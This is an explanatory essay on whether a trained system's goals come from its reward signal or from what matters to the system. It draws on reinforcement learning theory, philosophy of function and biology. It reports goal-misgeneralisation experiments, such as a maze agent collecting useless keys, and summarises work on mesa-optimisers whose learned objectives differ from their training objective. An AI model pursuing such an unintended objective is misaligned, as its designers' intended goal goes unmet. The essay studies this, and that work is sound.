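# Whether a learned system's objectives come from its training signal or from what matters to the system itself

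## The question and the terms it needs

A learned system is a machine or program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote out line by line. During training, one procedure scores how well the system did, and another changes the system to improve the score. People usually choose what earns a good score. Researchers in machine learning, animal learning, artificial life and the philosophy of biology disagree about whether the system therefore pursues what those people chose, for example whether a chess program trained on wins is trying to win. Some who doubt this point out that one score can fit several different aims equally well. Others argue that a system can have a goal in the full sense only if something matters to it, as food matters to an animal, and that no score from outside can make this so.

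A neural network steers a hypothetical robot around a room. The network is a program that uses a large number of adjustable values, called weights, to turn each camera picture into a movement of the wheels. The designers give the robot one point each time it reaches a mat. In training, the mat is always blue and in the north corner. The robot has a battery, and the room has a charging post, but charging earns no points. A lamp is also in view but affects nothing. After enough runs, the robot drives to the mat almost every time.

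In its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning describes a similar robot, which collects empty drink cans in an office. It gains one point for each can and loses three if its battery runs flat and it has to be rescued. Its designers therefore included the battery in the score, which the mat robot's designers did not do.

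### How a score changes a network

Before training, a network's weights are random and its output is noise. Training makes a very large number of small corrections to the weights, and the kinds of training differ mainly in where the corrections come from.

Next-word prediction is the first stage in building a language model. The network reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program looks up the token that actually follows and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. A probability of 0.1 for the right token gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7. The program then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Over a whole body of text, this procedure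 pushes up the average of Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives this as the stage's formal objective. No term in the sum represents truth or usefulness. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that models with only this training continue a text rather than follow instructions, and that they reproduce the patterns of their data indiscriminately, including misinformation.

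In supervised learning, people provide the right answers. An image classifier receives a photograph with the label "cat", and the program computes the loss from the probability the network gave that label. Developers of language models use the same method in the second stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, where they keep the next-word loss and apply it to chosen examples of instructions with good replies.

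A reinforcement learner has to try actions to find out which bring reward, because it isn't given the right answers. Early in training, the mat robot wanders and occasionally runs onto the mat by luck. It then receives a point, and the program adjusts the weights to make the preceding turns more likely in the same situations (the policy-gradient formula ties the size of each adjustment to the reward). An unnecessary swerve on the way to the mat is reinforced as much as the useful turns, and only many further runs average out its effect. The network need not receive the score as an input, and here the camera shows a mat, a post and a lamp but not the score.

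A language model may go through several such regimes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes between fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning, in which a learned judge evaluates the model's output, and reinforcement learning in which a program evaluates it, for instance by running a unit test on code the model wrote. The learned judge is often a reward model, a second network trained on thousands of human comparisons between pairs of answers.

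The training signal is the number a learning procedure uses to change a system. For the classifier it is the loss, and for the robot it is the points. The evaluator is whatever computes that number, and the standard is the criterion of success the evaluator applies. For the robot, the evaluator is a few lines of the designers' code and the standard is "reach the mat". If the designers copied those lines onto the robot's computer, the evaluator would then be inside the robot, but the standard would stay the same. Training produces a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, calls the policy the core of the agent because the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour.

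The word "fitness" has two uses. Instead of correcting weights gradually, the designers could build a hundred robots with slightly different weights, keep those that earn the most points, add random variations of them and repeat. Engineers who work this way call the points "fitness". In biology, fitness means success in leaving copies or descendants, which no one assigns.

### The reward hypothesis

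Reinforcement learning rests on Sutton's reward hypothesis that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that a learner receives over time. In the simplest case, the total over T steps is R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. A reward of −1 for every step spent in a maze expresses the goal of getting out fast. In chess, a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else expresses the goal of winning.

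*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for rewards that depend only on the latest experience, the hypothesis holds exactly when the preferences behind the goal meet five conditions. The preferences must rank every pair of outcomes and must never run in a circle. Mixing two outcomes with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, must not change which is preferred. When one outcome ranks between a better and a worse one, some mix of the better and the worse must be exactly as good as the middle one. When the same step is added before two outcomes, the strength of the preference between them may change only by a factor that depends on that step alone.

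A limit on how often a battery runs flat can violate the mixing condition. Suppose the owners of the mat robot want as many visits as possible, provided that it runs flat on fewer than one day in ten. Plan A brings five visits a day and never drains the battery. Plan B brings nine but drains it one day in eight, so the owners must choose A. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot follows the plan or stays parked at the post all day. Under B it now runs flat only one day in sixteen, which the owners accept, and it averages 4.5 visits a day against 2.5 under A. They now prefer B, although the same idle day was added to both plans. Bowling and colleagues work through an abstract case of this kind, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that bodily drives are similar. Because the body's variables have lethal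 limits, it argues, a drive works as a minimum to meet more than as a quantity to maximise. A penalty of three points for a flat battery does not capture such a limit, because four extra cans would outweigh it. The condition that every pair of outcomes can be ranked is also restrictive. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that it excludes anyone who holds that happiness and justice cannot be compared.

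Even where the conditions hold, the number has no meaning by itself. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward to a piece of syntax that gets its meaning from the preferences it stands for. Giving ten points for each visit to the mat, instead of one, would express the same preference for the mat.

All this concerns what a reward can express. Whether a system trained on a reward adopts the goal it expresses is a separate question, though the textbook moves from one to the other with little discussion: "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." The theorem also doesn't settle whose goal the reward expresses. Bowling and colleagues consider preferences held by the learner and preferences held by a designer, and the mathematics is valid for both.

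### Who evaluates, and by what standard

Sutton has since taken up the question of whose standard it is. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) draw on enactive theories of mind, which hold that perceiving and thinking consist in a creature's active interaction with its surroundings. They ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour, and whether its criteria of success arise from the system or come from outside. They answer for whole families of systems, including supervised learners, feedback controllers, reinforcement learners and self-maintaining organisms. The following examples take one familiar member of each family.

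| System | Does it evaluate its own behaviour? | Does the standard arise from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No; only a comparison with human labels shows whether an answer is right | No; people chose the labels |
| Thermostat | Yes, from moment to moment, against the set temperature | No; someone turned the dial |
| Mat robot | Yes, over whole runs, while it learns | No; the designers chose what earns a point |
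| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, on the enactive view, from its need to keep itself going |

A thermostat detects a gap between the room's temperature and its setting and acts to close it. Whether it has a goal depends on what "goal" means. In a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to describe the system that way. By that test, a thermostat may well have a goal even if nothing matters to it.

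Many reinforcement learners not only receive reward but also estimate value, the total reward to expect from a situation onwards. Halfway to the mat, the robot has earned nothing, but if it is a learner of this type, it already rates its position above one that faces the far wall. Rafiee and Sutton mean this longer view when they say that reinforcement learning judges behaviour by what it led to. But their "yes" applies to the robot as a learner. Once the designers fix the weights and switch the scoring off, the robot can go on driving to the mat without any evaluation.

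Rafiee and Sutton answer "no" on both counts for language models, which they hold imitate human text and cannot assess their own output without an external signal. That is too strong for some current training methods. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes procedures in which a model grades its own answers and the grades drive further training. The system is then its own evaluator, but the criteria may still be task instructions, grading rubrics or a set of principles, and people may have written all of them.

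Most of the dispute concerns the bacterium's second "yes". A bacterium takes in food, rebuilds its own parts and ceases to exist if it fails, so some events are good or bad for it whether or not anyone evaluates them. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) holds that a system has valuations of its own only if they rest on its own persistence, and that a machine can conform well to human goals while having none. One objection is that natural selection gave the bacterium its standard much as the designers gave the robot one. The boundary of "the system" is also open to dispute. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) classes an animal's hunger as internal but extrinsic, because hunger reaches the part that learns and decides as a stimulus from elsewhere in the body. Rafiee and Sutton count the whole self-maintaining body as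 the agent, so for them the need for food belongs to the agent.

### Three separate questions

One question is therefore where the standard comes from. The mat robot's standard is plainly not its own, but it is hard to say what would have to change to make it so. Having a battery to look after is not enough, because the can collector has one too, and its designers decided to deduct three points when it goes flat.

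What makes a feature of the room relevant is a different question. Rafiee and Sutton hold that anything resembles anything else in countless ways, and that an agent's goals and needs determine which resemblances count. In this sense, a feature is relevant if it bears on some goal, reward or condition of survival, so its relevance depends on which of these is considered. The charging post doesn't affect the robot's points over one short run, but it affects them a good deal over a week, because a robot with a flat battery can't reach the mats. The post also affects the robot's viability, its capacity to keep itself going, while the mats do not. The lamp affects neither points nor viability. An outside observer could work this out from the wiring and the scoring code, which suggests that relevance is an ordinary fact about causes and effects. On the enactive view, however, nothing in the room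 is relevant until there is a system with something at stake in it.

The learned objective is what the trained system actually pursues, as its choices in new situations show. ("Objective" can also mean the quantity that the designers set the training procedure to increase.) The learned objective can differ from the standard even when the designers supplied every part of that standard. In the training room, a policy earns full points whether it heads for mats, for anything blue, or for the north corner whatever lies there. This is underdetermination, where several objectives fit the same training signal equally well. More runs in the same room would not tell these objectives apart. To test which one the robot learned, the designers could lay a red mat in the south corner, drop a blue towel by the east wall, leave the north corner bare and watch where the robot goes.

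## What it means to say that a learned system has an objective

The word "objective" has at least four meanings, and each requires different evidence. Suppose the designers lay out the red mat and the blue towel, and the robot drives past both to the bare north corner. One designer concludes that the corner was its objective all along. Another replies that its objective was the mat, because they gave it points only for the mat. Both can be right, because they are using the word in different senses.

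One kind of objective is the training objective, which here is the expected number of points for reaching the mat. Anyone can find it in the scoring code without looking at the robot. It would be the same even if training had failed and the robot did nothing but spin.

A behaviour's acquired function is the effect that led training to keep it. Biologists say the heart's function is to pump blood, not to thump, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. The robot has a habit of steering left when the mat is on its left. If reward strengthened this habit because it brought the robot onto the mat, then bringing the robot onto the mat is the habit's function. A pointless swerve has no function, even if reward once strengthened it by luck. The evidence for a behaviour's function is its training history.

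To find the learned objective, the designers need a test like the one with the towel. Asking the system is not enough, even when it can answer. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that language models express consistent preferences between outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved. The quality of their work changed when a prompt urged them to try hard or gave them a role, but not when good work could bring about the outcomes they had said they preferred.

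Finally, the standard for success may be the system's own continued existence, which for a bacterium depends on food. By that standard, the charging post would be the most important thing in the robot's room. But a robot with a flat battery stays intact until someone charges it, and it is disputed whether self-maintenance gives even an organism goals.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a maze game in which a trained player's training objective, acquired function and learned objective differ. The maze contains keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the player made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although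 half the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

The training objective was always to open chests. Picking up keys had the function of making chests openable, because it led to reward only in that way. Yet something like "collect keys, and visit a chest now and then" predicts the player's behaviour in the new mazes. The player learned to collect keys because they open chests, and it keeps collecting them where this no longer helps it open any. Langosco and colleagues allow that some other objective might fit the same behaviour, so "collect keys" is a hypothesis about the player that tests in further mazes could refute.

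### Functions that learning confers

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how learning could give something inside a system a function without anyone intending it. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate his account with a rat in a box. When a light is on, pressing a lever brings food; when it is off, pressing brings nothing. A state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on, but at first it does not cause pressing. After enough rewarded presses, it does. Dretske says that learning has recruited the state to cause pressing because the state indicates that the light is on. On his account, the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light and comes to represent it.

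Dretske separates the question of what set off this particular press by the rat from the question of why the light leads to pressing and not to some other movement. The light set off the press. It leads to pressing because the rat learned the connection when pressing in the light brought food. The same two questions apply to a thermostat, but there an engineer wired the connection.

The mat robot partly fits this pattern. Its network forms a state that occurs when the mat is in view, and reward connects that state to steering towards the mat. But as Lockery and Stich point out, one thing can indicate many others. A wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth and, in a dry region, a year of heavy rain. The robot's state indicates a mat, something blue and the north corner, and in the training room reward depended on all three together. Dretske's account explains why the state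 controls the wheels, but not which of the three the state is about. The scoring code mentions only mats, but using it to choose among the three would mean relying on the designers' standard.

### Which kinds of training give a system a goal

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A pattern of activity in the network came to cause the answer "panda" because it occurs with pictures of pandas. This meets Dretske's conditions, yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. A heart also has a function, but people don't think of it as an agent.

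Butlin's remedy is to ask whether learning took account of what an output makes possible later. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how it can. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, it moves that estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount on later reward. Say the mat robot drives to the middle of the room. It earns nothing, so R is 0. If it rates the best action from the middle at 0.8, rates the drive there at 0.5 and has γ = 0.9, the sum is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, and its estimate for driving to the middle goes up. Over many runs, credit for the mat passes back in this way to the first turn. The robot ends up making that turn because of where it leads.

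AlexNet can't learn from the later effects of its answers, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, and its training wouldn't respond to such an effect if there were one. Butlin concludes that training like AlexNet's and training that is sensitive to later effects both give functions to parts of a system, but only the second gives the whole system a goal.

As one would hope, a spam filter trained on messages that people have labelled does not count as having the goal of a clean inbox, though some pattern inside it may have the function of detecting fake invoices. In use, its verdicts affect its later inputs, because spammers rewrite the messages it blocks, but its training ignored this. Replacing the labels with a reward for each correct verdict wouldn't change the result, because Butlin denies that learners are agents when their choices bring reward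 but leave the next situation unchanged, as when a gambler tries a row of slot machines to see which pays best. On his account, the filter would acquire a goal if its designers scored it on, say, a month's total of spam, and its learning took account of how today's blocking alters tomorrow's messages. His view is therefore slightly narrower than "reinforcement learning yields goals".

A language model trained by both prediction and reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Butlin compares GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word, with InstructGPT, a version that its developers then tuned by reinforcement learning on people's judgements. During GPT-3's training, its next input came from the training text regardless of what it had predicted, so it could not learn to choose a word for its effect on later ones. When people use GPT-3 to write, its words do become part of its input, but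 for Butlin that isn't enough unless this also happened during training. Reinforcement learning can provide such training, because a score for a whole reply can make the model more likely to produce an opening that leads to a good ending.

Butlin's later view seems to be more graded. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides about a paper he published in 2024, he treats an untuned chatbot as a borderline agent, because it may learn systematically from the text in front of it. He also accepts tuned chatbots as agents, on the slides' account, with the reservation that their training scored replies to single prompts and not whole conversations. A tuned model also has habits from both prediction and reward. Even within one sentence, its grammar may come from the first and its politeness from the second. Butlin can accommodate this because he holds that systems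 become agents gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of their outputs. But then there may be no single answer to whether the model as a whole has a goal.

A more serious problem is that Butlin's account can treat two robots differently even though they behave identically. Suppose the designers record every turn the trained robot makes and use supervised learning to make a second robot copy it perfectly. Both robots will drive to the bare north corner, and no test of their choices will tell them apart. On Butlin's account the original has a goal, even after its designers freeze its weights, and the copy has none. He accepts this, along with a similar verdict on "Swampman", an exact replica of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp and so has no history of learning. As *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains, the same thought experiment threatens a family of theories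 that derive content from the history of a structure, including Dretske's. The difference between the robots doesn't matter for predicting what they will do, but it does matter for deciding whether a robot that misses the mat has failed at something.

### Functions from present use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes a rival view, on which an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, regardless of its training history. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it to predict text. The function of a part of the system is whatever it does to contribute to that use, even if nobody knows about it. For example, certain minerals made Roman concrete durable in seawater by forming tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but on this view the minerals still had that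 function because the Romans wanted the concrete to be durable.

Suppose a family buys the mat robot, with its weights frozen, and uses it to carry a night light to the north corner. Carrying the light is now the robot's function, and the state that steers it there has the function of finding the corner, regardless of what that state was reinforced for during training. If the robot stops in the hall, it malfunctions. The argument for this view is that researchers who study the insides of networks usually want to know why a system works or fails at its present job, which may differ from the one it was trained for.

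That is a good reason for someone repairing the robot, but it gives little support to the idea that the objective belongs to the robot, since two identical robots in different households would have different functions. The function also doesn't predict behaviour. An owner who bought the maze player to open chests could say that it malfunctions when it chases spare keys, but would have to watch it to learn that it chases them.

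### Objectives represented inside the network

In AI safety, the distinction between a training objective and a learned objective owes much to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces also searches, for instance by comparing plans before it acts, they call the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and the criterion it uses its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which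 is one that happened to perform well in training.

In their example, all the doors in a maze are red during training, so the agent could learn to reach either doors or red things, much as with the blue mat. They also offer evolution as an analogy: it selected people for leaving descendants, yet people pursue their own aims and may decide not to have children. They acknowledge that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny.

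*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls an objective inferred from behaviour alone a behavioural objective. Even a bottle cap has one, the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The towel test also reveals a behavioural objective. The robot could have this objective without being a mesa-optimiser, because a network that turns blue pixels straight into wheel movements does not compare plans. Langosco and colleagues make the same point about their own results, which show systems competently pursuing the wrong goal but do not show any internal search.

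Even finding an objective inside a network might not settle what the system's objective is. In another experiment by the same researchers, a system learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. One component, the critic, estimated the value of each position, and another, the actor, used those estimates to learn which moves to make. The critic learned to value the end of the level most highly, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got that far, leaving behind the position that the critic rated highest. So the critic's values suggest the objective "reach the wall" and the actor's behaviour suggests "go right", but neither suggests "get the coin".

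### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that a system's goal is a fact independent of how an observer describes the system. They say agency requires four things: a boundary between system and surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. The boundary of a person with a stick may include or exclude the stick. Whether an action originates in the system depends on which causes an observer includes in the analysis. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the policy itself must change.

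The argument about goals relies on a result about inferring rewards from behaviour. If a reward function gives zero for everything, every course of action earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so the function is consistent with whatever a system does. It fits a robot that drives to a corner and would fit one that drives into a wall. Behaviour alone therefore never singles out one reward function. A further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of usefulness, must rule out the empty ones. Without such a principle, a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can have the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock can have the goal of rolling downhill.

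Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a policy's path on a small grid. Either the policy was heading for a particular square, with every accessible square as a possible target, or it was following a mechanical rule with no target. For a policy that kept travelling to where the goal used to be, the negative log-probability was 14.1 with a target and 30 without, which makes the first explanation about eight million times as likely. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the figures were 72 and 69, which favours the rule. These answers are definite, but they depend on the list of possible targets, which leaves out goals such as "make exactly the moves this policy makes" that would fit any path.

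Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspectives when it should be a property of systems. They instead sort systems into three classes by how they process information, and hold that agency requires processing rules that change with the system's own activity. But their examples show how hard it is to leave the observer out. They put on/off thermostats in the lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, in the middle one.

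Abel and colleagues concede that they have no formal proof, and their argument has a gap. Even if every verdict about goals needs a frame, the choice of frame doesn't have to be arbitrary. The designers can predict where to find the robot tomorrow if they treat it as seeking the north corner, but not if they treat it as having the zero reward function. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as one way to choose between frames.

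If they are right, much of the phrase "the system's own objective" still makes sense. The contents of the scoring code, the training history, and the robot's movement to the corner on the day of the test are facts that don't depend on the observer. An observer may describe that movement as seeking the corner or as driving north, and a test in a room with a longer north wall could separate the two. The word "own" is harder to defend because, as with an animal's hunger, whether scoring code on the robot's computer counts as part of the robot depends on where an observer draws the boundary. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, likewise distinguish being directed at a goal, which they trace to structures outside the thing being directed, from being self-directed. A robot could be strongly directed at a goal while being hardly self-directed.

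*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) replies that a system must draw its own boundary, because requiring an outside agent to draw it would start an infinite regress. The regress arises only if we must first establish that the outsider is an agent. Abel and colleagues could answer that a frame is a set of commitments and does not need another agent to certify it.

### Goals in a system's causal structure

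In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) tried to find a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer. Her animats were simulated creatures, each controlled by a network of at most eight on/off elements, with two sensors, two motors and up to four elements in between. Blocks fell towards them one at a time, and their fitness score rose when they caught blocks of size 1 and avoided blocks of size 3. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations, and 13 produced animats with perfect scores.

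Two of the perfect animats had very different wiring. In one, signals ran only forwards, from sensors to motors. In the other, the elements in between also acted on each other. Both could equally well be described as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, but Albantakis argues that this describes the rule she and her colleagues imposed. For a goal to mean something to the animat itself, it would have to be present in how the animat's parts constrain one another.

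To measure this, she uses integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. The theory gives each set of elements a value, Φ, which is roughly how much information about the elements' effects on one another is lost when the set is cut where the loss is smallest. A set forms a unit with its own boundary if its Φ is higher than that of any overlapping set. A network whose connections run only forwards has a Φ of zero because some part of it is always unaffected by the rest. On this view, the first animat is a cascade of switches and not a single thing that could have a goal. In the second, the two elements that act on each other form such a unit.

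The result depends on accepting a contested theory, and at most it supplies the boundary, not the second animat's goal. That animat's two-element core can make only very basic distinctions, such as "this way" against "that way", and Albantakis says that animats are still far from having intrinsic goals. Integration also made no difference to success in this task. Of the 13 perfect strains, six had feedback connections and seven did not. A harder task that required more memory did favour more integrated networks, but she holds that a forward-only network could in principle do any task with enough elements and time. If the mat robot's network runs only forwards from camera to wheels, her test rules out its having a goal of its own, however reliably it finds the mat. Adding feedback to the network could change that result even if the robot moved exactly as before.

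## Reward computed inside the system

The mat robot's designers could run the scoring code on the robot or on a laptop in the next room, and training would go the same way. When a rat eats a pellet, nothing outside the rat sends it a score, so whatever marks the pellet as a success has to be part of the rat.

### A critic inside the body

Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show an agent sending actions to an environment, which sends back situations and rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this picture seriously misleading as a guide to animals because it puts the source of reward in the outside world. To learn from a food pellet, a rat needs a signal that marks some events as better than others. The pellet is only an object, and the rat's own nervous system produces the signal, for example through its dopamine system, a set of brain cells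 that respond to unexpected food.

Singh and colleagues therefore split the environment box in two. The external environment contains the pellet and the lever. The internal environment contains the rat's muscles and organs, and the critic, their word for the evaluator. The remaining part is the learner, which receives reward signals and adjusts the policy. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that the "agent" of the theory is one component of an animal or robot, and that its "actions" may include releasing a hormone.

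The player in the coin game also had a critic, but that critic learned to predict reward. Barto calls this kind of critic an adaptive critic and counts it as part of the learner. The critic in the rat's internal environment supplies the reward that an adaptive critic learns to predict. On this account, a rat learns to value a light by learning that food follows it, but it doesn't have to learn that food is good.

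*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook, counts the critic as external to the learner, even though it presumes that the bodies of animals and robots compute rewards. Its reason is that whatever the learner cannot change at will belongs to the environment. A rat can choose to eat sawdust but not to find it rewarding. If it could choose what it found rewarding, it would have no reason to look for food.

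The critic is physically inside the animal's body, but a rule about applying the theory places it outside the learner. Whether hunger is the animal's own depends on whether "the animal" means the learner or the whole body, which neither the physiology nor the rule settles.

All of an animal's reward signals also come from inside the animal, so an internal source doesn't distinguish some of its rewards from others. Monkeys will work at mechanical puzzles for hours without being given anything in return. Psychologists call this motivation intrinsic, in contrast to working for food, but the reward signal comes from inside the monkey in both cases.

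### Which reward function serves fitness best

Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward function as given and works out how to maximise it. Singh and colleagues ask which reward function a learner ought to have. Their answer is relative to a particular agent, a set of environments in which it might find itself, and a measure of fitness. Suppose the agent, with its learning algorithm already fixed, has the reward function r. It lives out a lifetime in an environment picked at random from the set, which yields a history h of everything it perceived and did. A fitness function F then scores the whole history. The optimal reward function is

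r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where the maximum is over all the reward functions the agent could have, and E is the average over environments and over the luck of individual lifetimes. For a rat, F might be the number of its offspring while r responds to sugar.

This definition places one search inside another. The learner searches for behaviour that brings more reward during its lifetime, while an outer process searches across many lifetimes for a reward function that brings more fitness. For animals, the outer process is natural selection. In the experiment, a computer tried every candidate reward function on a list.

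The candidate reward functions include one that equals fitness, so the optimal reward function can never do worse than that one, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. This is true by definition, but only an experiment can show whether another function does better and what it rewards.

The experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* placed an agent in a 6×6 grid with barriers dividing it into four areas. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and these locations changed only between lifetimes. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one time step. Drinking stopped its thirst, which then returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent could not eat while thirsty. Fitness increased by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry, so it was in effect the number of meals, and drinking added nothing to it.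 The agent used Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

A reward function here assigns a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 such functions, with values between −1 and 1. The fitness-based ones had one value for being hungry and another for not being hungry, whatever the agent's thirst. The best function of all took thirst into account:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
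|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With this function, a hungry agent loses 0.05 at every step while it is thirsty, but only 0.01 once it has drunk. The difference of 0.04 is the thirst penalty, and fitness peaked at that value. The calculation leaves out the bottom row because the agents were rarely in those states. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some functions kept the agents free of thirst for much more of their lives but produced fewer meals, because relief from thirst brought so much reward that the agents neglected food.

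Drinking helps only because it makes later meals possible. Under a fitness-based reward, the agent gets no reward for drinking itself and has to learn its value from the meals that follow. Under the thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately. Thirst prevents eating in every environment, so the reward function can include that fact from the start, but the locations of food and water vary, so each agent still has to learn them. Singh and colleagues note that a fitness-based reward would be enough if the agent had enough time to learn, its environment did not change, and its learning method was certain to reach the best policy.

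The thirst penalty breaks a rule in Sutton and Barto's textbook that designers should use reward to convey what they want done, not how to do it. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for anyone who sets rewards by intuition, since an agent can learn to collect the reward for a subgoal without ever reaching the goal, but they found their own function through an extensive search.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether internal rewards can make up for an agent's limits. A simulated bird searches for a worm at the ends of three corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, so when the worm is farther away than that, a reward only for eating worms gives it no reason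 to prefer any direction. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place, which made it search systematically.

A bird that could not look ahead behaved randomly under either reward. At intermediate planning depths the bonus helped greatly, in some cases as much as looking two steps further ahead. Once the bird could look eight steps ahead, it could always plan a route to the worm, and no bonus improved on the plain reward.

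In another version, the bird couldn't see the worm until it was on the same square. Singh and colleagues report that with a reward for worms alone, it ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for a bird moving at random. It got stuck because it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. With the bonus it ate 408.7. But the bonus only partly made up for the missing memory. In Sorg and colleagues' tests, a bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate 0.115 worms per step, against 0.075 for a bird with the best reward and no such memory.

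Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels about human desires. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best to care only about how many descendants it has, but an agent without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex. The best reward therefore depends on the learner's abilities as well as fitness, and the standard a critic applies can differ from the one by which the critic was selected.

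### Reward as a return towards balance

The optimal reward framework doesn't specify how a critic works out a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that reward measures how far an outcome brings the body back towards balance. Homeostasis is the process by which a body holds its temperature, blood sugar and other internal variables within narrow limits. In the theory, each variable has a set point, its ideal level. The animal's drive, D, measures its distance from all its set points together, and the reward for an outcome is the fall in drive:

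r = D(before) − D(after)

In an example with a single variable, energy, the set point is 100, drive is the squared distance from it, and reward is the reduction in drive. An animal at level 60 is 40 units short, so its drive is 1,600. Food that adds 20 units brings it to 80 and lowers its drive to 400, so the reward is 1,200. For an animal that starts at 80, the same food lowers the drive from 400 to 0, so the reward is 400. For an animal already at 100, the food overshoots the set point and raises the drive from 0 to 400, so the reward is −400.

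This definition has the advantage of not being circular. In theories of learning, animals seek reward, and some theories define reward as whatever animals seek. Keramati and Gutkin instead define reward in terms of the body's stability, which an experimenter can measure without watching what the animal chooses.

With several variables, their formula for drive is

D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the level of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point. If n = 4 and m = 2, a single variable gives the squared distance again, but two variables affect each other. Suppose the animal at energy level 60 is also 40 units short of water. Its drive is then about 2,263, and the 20 units of food reduce it to about 1,649. The reward is about 613, roughly half of what the food was worth to an animal that was only hungry. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need does weaken another in this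 way. Hunger, for example, inhibits sexual behaviour.

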